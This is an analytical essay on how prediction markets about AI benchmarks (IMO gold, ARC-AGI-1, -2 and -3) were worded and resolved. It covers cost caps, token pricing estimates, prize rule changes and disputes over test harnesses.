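| Manifold, the bettors' word | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | 45% | Yes |
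| Manifold, jack's market | Students' time limit; reported within a month | 38% | Terms met |
| Manifold, several olympiads | AI wins gold before the end of 2025 | – | Yes |
| Manifold, public access | Some outsiders can use the AI before the contest | – | No |
| Manifold, prior publication | Model public or described in detail before the contest | 12% | Trading at 5% |
| Struct, for Polymarket 2025 | Grand Challenge and AIMO Prize as sources | About 30% in earlier months, by a trader's account | Yes at 0.1 cents around the deadline |
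| Metaculus, open-source AI | Open-source system; latest olympiad paper | Median 21 June 2026 | Open; median August 2026 |
| Metaculus, public model | Publicly available language model | Median 10 January 2026 | Open; median 7 July 2026 |

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says that traders in prediction markets had thought a gold in 2025 unlikely. This is a fair description of the first two rows of the table, although 45% is close to even odds and the same market had been above 80% six months earlier. The lower prices further down don't support the claim, because those traders were also forecasting something else.

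### Following the text or the intention

The argument for a strict reading is that people had bet on the wording of the rules. Someone who bought no on Polymarket at 70 cents may have followed the links, learned that a private system could not win either contest, and judged correctly that the leading companies would keep their systems private. If Polymarket had paid yes because an AI had plainly reached gold standard, it would have taken money from people who had read the terms and given it to people who had read only the title. The trader who sold yes in the public-access market had also correctly forecast release dates, and would be rewarded for it only if the verdict followed the text.

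The case for reading a question by its intent is stronger when the text no longer works as its author expected. Polymarket named two sources, one of which had stopped functioning, so a question that appeared to be about AI and mathematics had become a question about the award of the AIMO Prize. Few traders are likely to have wanted to bet on that. Outsiders also quote these prices as forecasts of AI progress, and a price near zero in December 2025 would have badly misled anyone who saw only the market's title.

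Traders' own positions can affect how they interpret the intention, as in the argument over whether the 2024 paper could settle the bettors' market. Eric Neyman, who had just bet 10,000 mana on no, quoted the words "built before the IMO". AdamK thought a model that had never seen the 2024 problems would settle the bet "at least in spirit", and joked about the mana that people betting on no might still waste.

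AdamK's position was reasonable, and forecasters had accepted a similar one elsewhere. A Metaculus question by qumeric (2022), *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, concerned the informatics olympiad, a programming contest. It resolved as of 3 February 2025, months before that year's contest. An OpenAI paper from the same month reported that o3 had reached gold on the 2024 problems. Christiano sided with the text of the mathematics bet over its spirit, though both readings had respectable defenders.

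The creator of the public-access market used both methods, and both led to a "no" resolution. The creator excluded the unreleased systems based on the text, which required that outsiders could run the model and produce gold-level solutions. For Gemini, the creator relied on the rule's stated aim of keeping the solutions away from the model. Using both methods is defensible because the text clearly excluded internal tools but did not specify how much help a person could give, and it did not forbid hints or repeated sampling.

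The best general rule for these markets is probably to follow the text where it gives an answer and use the stated intention to fill gaps. This rule works best when the resolver fills the gaps before the result, as jack did with the deadline and Christiano did with his list of conditions. A promise to seek consensus afterwards is much weaker, because by then every trader knows which answer benefits them.

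Some market authors had adapted by the next olympiad. Manifold's *Open-Source AI model gets perfect IMO 2026 score?* allowed parallel reasoning within the students' time limit and accepted both formal and natural-language proofs. It also addressed the argument over Gemini, requiring an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) but allowing a private harness. But the rules did not specify when the developer had to release the model. When RedNote reported its perfect score, it had only promised a release, so traders had to work out whether a promise was enough.

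## OpenAI's o3 and the cost limit on ARC-AGI-1

Bets on an olympiad gold medal depended mostly on who could use the winning system and who marked its proofs. ARC-AGI puzzles need no human markers because a computer can check each answer against the correct one. But when OpenAI's o3 model passed 85% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in December 2024, traders had to ask how much the attempt had cost.

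### The prize and the public leaderboard

François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize in April 2024, and in June it opened a contest with more than $1 million in prizes. To win the grand prize, a program had to solve 85% of the private evaluation set, 100 puzzles that the organisers keep offline. Kaggle ran each entry for up to 12 hours on one P100, a graphics processor made by Nvidia, according to a post ARC Prize (2024) published the day after the launch. Entries had no internet access, so models such as GPT-4o and Claude, which run only on their owners' servers, were excluded, but entrants could use open models such as Llama 3.

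Winners also had to put their methods and code into the public domain. A company that reached 85% with a private system would not win, and the organisers planned to keep the prize open until somebody reproduced the work openly.

The organisers called the 85% target "somewhat arbitrary". They had considered 95% to 100% but chose the lower figure partly to allow for flaws in the puzzles. At the launch they wrongly equated 85% with the average human score on the public evaluation set, and corrected the error within a day. Traders on Manifold and forecasters on Metaculus adopted the same threshold.

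ARC Prize also opened a public leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, for systems that needed the internet. It offered no prize and set no limit on hardware, but a system could cost no more than $10,000 to run. The organisers would refund up to $2,500 of the cost of verifying a new record. They hoped the gap between the two amounts would encourage people to write efficient programs.

The ARC-AGI public leaderboard initially took its scores from the public evaluation set, 400 puzzles whose solutions are available online. To catch programs fitted too closely to those puzzles, ARC Prize also ran each program on a semi-private set of 100. Outsiders cannot see these 100 puzzles, but the puzzles do pass through the servers of the companies whose models ARC Prize tests. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that a program that won a 2020 contest scored 39% on the public set but 17%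 on the semi-private one.

That launch post gave the $10,000 limit but did not specify which set it applied to. The limit would allow $25 per puzzle for the 400 public puzzles alone, $100 per puzzle for the semi-private set alone, or $20 per puzzle for both sets together.

The organisers' later practice supports the most generous reading. On 18 December 2024, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* described the leaderboard as using the 100 semi-private puzzles, and two days later the organisers applied the limit to o3's run on that set. ARC Prize's current testing policy explicitly caps each semi-private run at $10,000. But anyone who bet on the public set, as some Manifold traders did, still had to decide whether the same limit should cover four times as many puzzles.

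### What o3 scored

ARC Prize tested o3 at two settings that OpenAI had chosen. In the cheaper runs, the model produced six samples, or separate attempts, for each puzzle. In the expensive runs it produced 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported these scores on 20 December:

| Puzzle set | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
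| Semi-private (100 puzzles) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public (400 puzzles) | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The best score on the leaderboard two days earlier was 53.6%, by a program Jeremy Berman had built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The organisers ruled that the o3 run that scored 75.7% was within the $10,000 limit and put it in first place. The run that scored 87.5% was far over the limit.

OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set, a separate and easier group of puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Such training is allowed, but it makes o3 harder to compare with models that did not have it. ARC Prize's later post *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) said the training had included 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, this could include public evaluation puzzles, which would make the public scores less trustworthy without affecting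 the semi-private ones.

The scores show no sign of heavy memorisation. OpenAI's o3 scored higher on the public set than on the semi-private set, by 7.1 points in the cheaper runs and 4 points in the expensive ones. Under its current policy for ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize accepts a gap of up to 10 points because the public puzzles are easier.

ARC Prize had also promised to publish reproducible open-source code alongside high scores on its leaderboard. But o3 was neither open nor on sale, so nobody outside OpenAI could rerun it. ARC Prize released the prompt and the model's attempts from the expensive runs, which let outsiders check the answers but not the cost of producing them.

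The cost of o3's run did not prevent some forecasting questions from resolving. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* resolved to 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. Its four forecasters had given a median date of 8 July 2026, about a year and a half later. Yet a question with nearly the same headline, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024), was still open in November 2025, with an estimate of 18 June 2026.

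Even without a cost limit, o3's score of 87.5% only narrowly passed the 85% threshold. With 100 puzzles, the standard error at that score is about 3.3 points, so a slightly different selection of puzzles could have put o3 below 85%. Its 91.5% on the public set is stronger evidence that it could exceed the threshold, at least on the easier puzzles.

### Putting a price on an unreleased model

AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. The cheaper o3 runs used 33.5 million tokens on the semi-private set and 111 million on the public set. Their cost depended on the price per token, which OpenAI had not published.

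The organisers' first estimate used a rate of about $60 per million tokens. Their page no longer shows that estimate, but on the day of the announcement Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for the cheaper public run. The organisers switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, $600 per million tokens, on 24 March 2025, and to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, on 10 December 2025. The table applies each rate to the same token counts.

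| Run | Tokens | At $60 per million | At $80 per million | At $600 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 6 samples | 33.5 million | $2,010 | $2,680 | $20,100 |
| Public, 6 samples | 111 million | $6,660 | $8,880 | $66,600 |
| Both sets, 6 samples | 144.5 million | $8,670 | $11,560 | $86,700 |
| Semi-private, 1,024 samples | 5.7 billion | $342,000 | $456,000 | $3.42 million |
| Public, 1,024 samples | 9.5 billion | $570,000 | $760,000 | $5.7 million |

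The cheaper semi-private run reaches the $10,000 limit at about $299 per million tokens, and the public run reaches it at $90. If the limit has to cover both sets together, they reach it at $69, which is between the original rate and o3-pro's. At $80, each run fits within the limit separately, but the two together exceed it by $1,560.

o3's claim to first place could have been lost and regained without anyone running the model again, because the run that scored 75.7% was within the cost limit at the original price, over it at o1-pro's price and within it again at o3-pro's. The organisers did not treat the March estimate as grounds for disqualification, and in April 2025 they still described the cheaper run as having been eligible for the leaderboard.

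The costs on the organisers' page are based on two different price lists. The December 2025 update changed three of the four rows to o3-pro's rate but left the cheaper public run at $66,772, which is based on o1-pro's rate. The table therefore shows the cheaper public run costing 25 times as much as the cheaper semi-private run, although it used only 3.3 times as many tokens. A resolver who relied on that row would put the run well over the limit, but at o3-pro's rate it is under.

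News reports added to the confusion. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reported that the estimate for the expensive setting had risen in March from about $3,000 to as much as $30,000. Data Phoenix put the cheaper setting at about $200 per task, which fits o1-pro's price, and said that the expensive one used about 172 times as much computing. Those figures imply about $34,400 per task for the expensive setting, but Data Phoenix gave $3,400.

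Willison used the same factor of 172 to estimate that the expensive public run cost $1,148,444. The token counts suggest about half that, $570,000 at the original rate, because that run used only 86 times as many tokens as the cheaper one. On the semi-private set, the expensive run used 170 times as many tokens, close to the organisers' figure. ARC Prize did not explain why the model used fewer tokens per sample in the expensive public run.

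Waiting for an official price did not help. In April 2025 OpenAI released a product called o3, but told ARC Prize that it was a different model from the one tested in December and that the earlier level of computing was not available in it. On the semi-private set, the new o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against reporting the 82% figure, because the puzzles that came back first tended to be easier. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%.

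OpenAI never sold the model that had scored 87.5%, so every estimate of its cost borrows the price of another product.

### Greenblatt's market on the public set

Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had held the leaderboard's first top score, 42% on the public set. His system used GPT-4o to write and revise many small programs for each puzzle, then selected the most promising. He also created a Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, for people who wanted to bet on closed models. It had separate answers for several dates, the first of which was 1 January 2025, twelve days after the o3 announcement.

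Greenblatt anticipated a model like o3 in his terms. He would count a result from the day somebody first reported it, even if lack of public access delayed its submission to the leaderboard. He would exclude systems whose semi-private scores suggested heavy overfitting to the public puzzles. He would also apply a cost restriction "roughly in line with" the $10,000 limit, but said it was unclear how to treat private models with no known price.

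After the announcement, one trader sold 477 mana of yes for the first date and wrote that the cheaper run's 83% was "so close" and that they had lost out by trading too fast, before reading the fine print. Another user later suggested that the answer was no, because o3 had passed 85% only at a cost well above the limit. Manifold shows that date as resolved no.

The problem Greenblatt had warned about was real, but it did not affect the verdict, which was right at any plausible price. The cheaper run scored 82.8%, too low to pass regardless of cost. The expensive run scored high enough, at 91.5%, but its 9.5 billion tokens would have cost $10,000 or less only if OpenAI had charged no more than about $1.05 per million, less than a fiftieth of the lowest estimate.

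In the cheaper run, o3 scored 82.8% on 400 puzzles, about nine puzzles short of 85%. If it had solved those nine, Greenblatt would have needed to know the run's cost to decide whether it counted. At the original rate the run cost $6,660, which was within the limit. The organisers' new estimate in March 2025 would have raised that to about $66,600, which was over it, and o3-pro's rate would have brought it back down to $8,880 in December 2025. Waiting a few months for better information would therefore have changed the answer from yes to no.

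OpenAI could also have chosen a setting between six and 1,024 samples. Suppose that the public score rises by the same amount each time the number of tokens doubles. Going from 82.8% to 85% is about a quarter of the way to 91.5%, so it would take about a quarter of the doublings between the two runs:

111 million × (9,500 / 111)^(2.2 / 8.7) ≈ 342 million tokens

That would have cost about $20,500 at the original rate. Greenblatt would then have had to decide whether twice the limit was still "roughly in line" with it. On the semi-private set, reaching 85% would have cost about $115,000 under the same assumption, so the choice of puzzles affected the cost more than the difference between $60 and $80 per million. These figures are rough because there were only two runs on each set.

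### Pfau's market on the grand prize

Jacob Pfau's Manifold market, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, concerned the Kaggle contest. It required a score of at least 85% on the private set, and Pfau promised not to change the question if Chollet's team changed the prize requirements in 2025.

O3's score of 87.5% could not settle this market. The model was ineligible for the contest because it needed the internet and came from a closed company, and ARC Prize had tested it on the semi-private set. In December 2024 traders put the chance of yes at 49%. They had some reason to think 85% was within reach, because the organisers reported that a large ensemble of low-cost Kaggle entries could already score 81% on the private set. But the prize required a single entry that ran within Kaggle's limits, and the ensemble combined many programs.

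A few months later, the organisers made the change Pfau had planned for, moving the grand prize for the 2025 contest to the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Pfau's clause protected traders from being caught out by the switch. One user in the market's comments hoped that the contest's fine print had given notice of it, because otherwise it would be unfair to people who had put a lot of work into their solutions.

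It also made the title inconsistent with the terms. Nobody could now claim a grand prize for solving the old puzzles, but the terms still allowed a yes if someone reached 85% on the old private set. Between February and June 2025, the words "(v1, 2024 dataset)" were added to the title. Traders could then see which puzzles the question was about, but the word "claimed" remained.

Another weakness of the fixed threshold was that ARC Prize alone controlled the old private set, and its contest no longer ranked entries on it. A team that thought it had reached 85% would have needed the organisers to run a special test. "Yes" traders therefore needed somebody to test a good enough program as well as build one.

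Manifold's prices fell as the year went on. In June 2025, Manifold listed Pfau's market at 20% and another question, on whether the grand prize would be claimed before January 2026, at 12%. The second question's title didn't specify a version of the puzzles. If its traders assumed that it covered the harder set, which the prize had moved to, its lower price made sense.

A later copy of a Manifold page showed Pfau's market at 12%, and in February 2026, more than a month after the deadline, Manifold still listed it at 7%. The evidence favors resolving the market to no. ARC Prize announced on 5 December 2025, after that year's contest had ended, that the grand prize remained unclaimed. However, the announcement fits the market's title better than its terms, because it concerns the new puzzles.

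Pfau had also corrected the deadline from "in 2025" to "by end of 2025" after a trader asked what would happen if somebody won in 2024. Under the original wording, a 2024 win would have resolved the question to no.

### Whether to cap the cost

The organisers' main argument for a cap is that, without one, a program with enough computing power could score highly by search instead of reasoning. It could try every combination of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples. ARC Prize's launch post said that this could solve the puzzles and would not be very expensive for someone with a data centre.

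If the search is that cheap, a limit of $10,000 might not prevent it. But by December 2024 the organisers put the best result from basic brute-force search at about 50%, so the claim that it could reach 85% remained untested. They also denied that brute force alone explained o3's scores, arguing that GPT-4 could not have reached them with any amount of extra computing.

A second argument comes from Chollet's 2019 paper, which defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill. On this view, efficiency is part of what the puzzles are meant to measure. ARC Prize extended the idea to computing, which is a different kind of efficiency, because a system can learn from very few examples and still use a great deal of electricity. Someone who only wants to know when AI will be able to solve the puzzles does not have to accept either definition.

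The comparison with people is easier to defend. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. At o3-pro's rate, the cheaper semi-private run cost about $27 per puzzle and the expensive one $4,560. An employer choosing between a person and a machine would care about that difference, which a headline score of 87.5% does not show.

A time limit would not have been a good substitute for the cost limit. In the expensive semi-private run, o3 used 170 times as many tokens as in the cheaper one but took only about 11 times as long, 13.8 minutes per puzzle instead of 1.3. OpenAI evidently ran many samples at once. The olympiad bets that limited only the hours also left parallel computation unlimited.

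After the launch, people complained most often about the contest's limits on computing power and its ban on internet access. As in the AIMO progress prizes, such limits can keep the best systems out of the results. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology scored 61.9% on the public set, but its method needed more computing power than the contest allowed. The Decoder reported that nobody had therefore tested it on the private set. The public leaderboard partly solved this problem. The team later made a joint submission with researchers at Cornell that scored 47.5% on the semi-private set, which was a useful check on the public score.

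The most serious objection to using a dollar limit in a bet is that sellers set the price. ARC Prize uses retail rates, which include a company's profit, instead of the cost of running the computers. A company could bring a system under the limit by cutting its price, without improving the model or the hardware. Someone who had bet on a technical advance would then win or lose because of a pricing decision.

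Kaggle's limit avoids this by specifying a processor and a number of hours, but it works only for programs that their owners are willing to hand over. A limit on tokens would be easy to check and would not depend on prices, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. The organisers acknowledged that the industry still had to work out the best measure of efficiency, and meanwhile they required every reported score to include the cost.

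A cost cap is easiest to justify when the question is about practical use or when a sponsor wants small teams to compete, and harder to justify when people use the answer to forecast what AI will be able to do. For forecasting, the uncapped 87.5% was the more informative score in December 2024, because it showed that a system could reach the threshold at some price, and the organisers expected that price to fall quickly.

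There were good reasons for the cost limits in Greenblatt's and Pfau's markets, but an outsider could not learn from either market that a machine had already passed 85%. A bettor who wants a cost limit can remove much of the doubt by specifying in advance which set of puzzles the money must cover, which price list applies and its date, and whether a model without a price counts.

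## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: prize conditions and test software

By 2025 the ARC Prize contest had moved to ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. Entrants still had to publish their work and run it offline on cheap hardware. Neither condition applied to commercial models, so "the top score on ARC-AGI-2" could mean either the best contest score or the best commercial score, which were very different.

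### The prize score of 2025

The organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), records 1,455 teams and a best score of 24% on the private set, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Entrants were limited to about $50 for 120 puzzles, or $0.42 each. Systems outside the contest scored much higher. On 5 December 2025 ARC Prize reported a verified score of 54% for a system by the start-up Poetiq, according to IntuitionLabs. Later that month Poetiq announced 75% on the public puzzles, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) put the cost at just under $8 per puzzle, about 40 times that of the winning entry.

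Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* depended on the score of the submission that won the organisers' Top Score Prize. A trader who had bet on no wasn't sure that the title and description matched, and pointed out that a commercial model might score much higher than any prize entry. After another trader explained the contest's rules, the two agreed that the market was not about whether "ANY AI lab can get 50% under ANY conditions".

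Others still reacted to news about commercial models. One trader reported losing out when a linked market rose above 50% in anticipation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and the model then disappointed. In July 2025 another bettor bet on rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2, reasoning that AI usually solves a benchmark soon after a model scores above 10% on it. But the price had not moved when Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took the lead among commercial systems, and this made the bettor suspicious enough to read the terms. Neither Grok 4 nor any commercial model that beat it would count, so the bettor sold. When a price doesn't move after news that seems relevant, other traders may have read the terms more carefully.

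The market resolved to no on 5 December, the day ARC Prize reported Poetiq's score of 54%. If its criteria had counted any verified system, it would have resolved to yes.

In a companion market, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, traders bet on which range the prize score would fall into. At one point they expected a score of 41.5% on average and gave the correct range, 20–30%, a 23% chance. They also gave scores of 50% or more a combined 25.5% chance, while the same page listed the yes-or-no market at 16%. The two prices should have matched because both markets used the same prize. The difference could reflect confusion about commercial models, but it could also reflect thin trading, as only 29 people had traded in the companion market.

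### Results and prizes in 2026

A year later, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The gap between contest entries and commercial models had almost closed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had the best commercial score on ARC Prize's *Results* page, at 95.8%.

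In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026), a contestant, reports that entries ran for up to twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics cards. To fit an open model with 176 billion parameters onto those cards, Frieder removed some of its specialised parts and stored others at three bits per number. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and a final stage revised their answers.

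Frieder's system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which used the semi-private set, but the prizes depended on the private set. With 120 puzzles, the standard error at that score is about three points, so a team slightly above 85% on the leaderboard could easily have fallen below 85% in the final ranking.

It is harder to say what the teams won, because the organisers used the name "Grand Prize" for three different things in 15 months. The 2025 amount comes from eWeek, and the condition for winning it comes from ARC Prize. The other two rows come from successive versions of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page.

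| Rules as of | What won the Grand Prize | Amount | Separate bonus for 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | More than 85% on the private set | $700,000, split among up to five teams | None |
| March 2026 | The top score, whatever it was | $425,000 for first place | $200,000 |
| June 2026 | The best write-up of a solution | $275,000 | $150,000 |

In March the organisers said 2026 would be the last year for ARC-AGI-2 in the contest, so "the grand prize will be awarded this year to the top score". By June, ARC Prize had given the name "grand prize" to an award for the best write-up, with judges scoring each entry from 0 to 5 on six criteria. First place on the leaderboard now paid $75,000.

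The reported payments are consistent with the June rules. Faisal says that the four teams shared a $150,000 bonus and that Chen received roughly $450,000 in total. If the teams split the bonus equally, Chen's share was $37,500. First place on ARC-AGI-2 and second place on ARC-AGI-3 would add $75,000 and $15,000, for a total of $127,500. The $275,000 Grand Prize would bring that to $402,500, and awards for papers could account for the rest. Without the Grand Prize, Chen would have needed more than $320,000 from the paper prizes, whose main pool was $375,000 according to ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* page.

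Chen therefore almost certainly won the Grand Prize, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reported. But EconoTimes linked the prize to the 91.25% score, whereas under the June rules the write-up determined the winner.

The organisers also departed from the written terms of the bonus by splitting it among four teams. In both versions of the page, ARC Prize had offered the bonus to the "first eligible solution" that reached 85%. It had also reserved the right to issue more or fewer awards in keeping with the spirit of the contest, so the teams had little ground for complaint. A bet on which team would win the bonus would have had four correct answers instead of one.

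### The market on "any portion" of the Grand Prize

These changes matter for Manifold's market *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* It would resolve to yes if ARC Prize announced and awarded "any portion of the $1 million Grand Prize" before the deadline. Its primary rule required a winning submission to score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor. Under another clause, if the test or threshold changed, the market would depend on a payout of "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize", or a public and binding commitment to pay it.

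The Grand Prize was $700,000 in 2025, and the 2026 contest had two, $275,000 for ARC-AGI-2 and $700,000 for ARC-AGI-3, so none was worth $1 million. The $1 million figure was plainly a mistake in describing a real prize. A trader betting on no could argue that nobody can receive a portion of a prize that does not exist, but that reading would have made yes impossible from the start.

A better argument for no is that the $275,000 was for a write-up, while the money for reaching 85% was called a bonus, so a team could in principle have won this Grand Prize with a lower score. But Chen won the Grand Prize and also scored well above 85%. The evidence therefore strongly favours yes, since the result satisfies both the primary rule and the clause about changes.

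The clause may have supported a yes resolution before anyone reached 85%. In March 2026 ARC Prize promised the grand prize to the top score and listed the money as guaranteed. That could count as a public commitment to pay. However, first place also depended on an interview and the type of solution, and the organisers kept their general discretion.

Traders do not seem to have given this much weight. The price was 55% in a copy of the market from Manifold in December 2025, 46% in February and 45% in June. About eight months before the deadline, an automated trader bet on no and estimated the chance of yes at 12%. It cited the 61-point gap between the best contest entry and 85%, and took the announcement of ARC-AGI-3 as a sign that the organisers expected the prize to stay unclaimed. By then the organisers had promised to award it. The trader was also wrong about the technology, since the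 gap closed within the year.

The larger Grand Prize went unclaimed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* page reserved the $700,000 for an eligible program that scored 100%, and the competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Reports that "the ARC Grand Prize remains unclaimed" and that Chen had won it could therefore both be accurate on the same day.

### What a model can remember between moves

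ARC-AGI-3 added a new source of disagreement. The model plays each game without instructions, choosing an action after every new grid of coloured cells. Its score depends on how many actions it needs on each level compared with the median for people who were new to the game and completed that level. A score of 100% means the model completed every level in no more actions than the human median.

A game can last hundreds of moves, so the result depends heavily on what the harness lets the model remember. The organisers at first tested every model through the same simple harness and ruled out custom ones. The Decoder reported when the benchmark launched in March 2026 that the organisers wanted to measure the model's own intelligence, not that of the people who had built tools for the task. Tests with Duke University supported the decision. With a handmade harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6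 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI objected in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the low score to what happened after each move. With the official harness, a turn went roughly like this:

1. The model received the current grid, a record of past moves and the brief notes it had made.
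2. It reasoned privately about how the game worked and what to try.
3. It chose an action and could add a visible note.
4. The harness discarded the private reasoning. If the history had grown beyond 175,000 characters, it also deleted the oldest messages.

The model might therefore see that it had pushed a block left 50 moves earlier, but not why. Unless it had written its theory in a note, it had to work out the game again. OpenAI changed the last step by turning on two settings that it also uses in its products. One kept the private reasoning for later moves, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

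OpenAI had tested the change only on the public games, so the 38.3% score could not replace the official 7.8%, which came from the semi-private games. There is no simple way to convert scores between the two sets. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects lower scores on them, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them even with the official harness.

In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on the semi-private set. It called its own software the Standard harness and the version with the company's memory features the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting:

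| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

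Astra scored 34 points higher using the adapter with no reasoning effort than using the Standard harness at maximum effort. With no reasoning effort, there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so the fuller record of the conversation probably explains much of the improvement. The adapter also made the test cheaper at every effort level. By contrast, OpenAI had raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 by using far more computing.

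All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. A market that copied this limit into its terms would have excluded every score in the table, while one that followed the organisers' leaderboard would have accepted them.

### Which harness is fairer

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on two grounds. It gives every company's model the same interface, so people can compare them directly, and the organisers believe that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The model gets all the information it needs and must decide what to write down. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so outsiders also learn less about how the model succeeded.

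OpenAI answers that a test always measures the model together with its settings. It trained its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way, so removing the reasoning produces a score for a system hardly anyone uses. The Decoder also reported a disagreement over whether ARC Prize had tested the model through an older interface that lacked some features.

OpenAI's case is stronger if the goal is to measure what the models can do. The organisers originally objected to tools built for particular games, and neither memory setting contains knowledge of the games. The comparison with people also favours the adapter, because human testers did not forget their theory of the game after every move, although they had no scratch pad. The Standard harness remains useful for the narrower purpose of testing how well a model manages when its written notes are its only memory.

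Custom harnesses show why some limit on test software is still necessary. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public set this way, compared with 38.3% using OpenAI's settings and 13.3% with the official harness. ARC Prize had not verified the result. The researchers also raised the score by rerunning any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and keeping the better score.

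In February 2026, while people were trading, the creator of Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* tried to clarify which harnesses would count. General-purpose harnesses, such as the programming tools Claude Code and Codex, would be allowed, but not ones built for ARC-AGI. If the same rule were applied to ARC-AGI-3, the Provider Adapter would clearly count. The method of Zeng and colleagues would be harder to classify, because they designed it for games with unknown rules but did not write in the rules of any particular game.

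After the September test, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score and label them. But its *Results* page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 without naming a harness. Many news reports made the same comparison. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the two numbers came from different tests, and acknowledges that its publisher, The Next Web, had made this mistake too. With the Standard harness for both models, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

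The choice of harness can also change which model scores highest. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%, and the *Results* page lists it at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter. The corresponding figures for Google's Gemini 4 Argon were 49.8% and 97.5%. A bet on which company had the best ARC-AGI-3 score at the end of November would therefore have gone to OpenAI with the adapter and to Anthropic with the Standard harness.

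### Which score the markets select

The resolution source for Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* was the organisers' verified leaderboard, so OpenAI's own test in July and the higher scores from Zeng and colleagues did not count. The terms did not specify whether to use the Standard harness or the adapter, but this did not affect the outcome because GPT-6 Astra passed 50% with both on the same day. The answer for "before January 1 2027", which had traded at 52% in June, was therefore yes.

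The same result settles Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* in OpenAI's favour. In April the creator was inclined to exclude third-party harnesses and count only fairly plain language models, but had not made a final decision. If Astra had scored 45% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, traders would have had to argue about whether the adapter was "third-party", since it came from the model's own developer. It was not third-party in the ordinary sense, but the creator's preference for fairly plain models would have been a reason to exclude it.

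The organisers had already made their scoring rules more generous after trading began in the market on when a model would reach 50%. The market's creator decided to follow the new scores because the data needed to calculate the old ones were not public. Scoring changes can therefore make a threshold easier or harder to reach without anyone editing the market.

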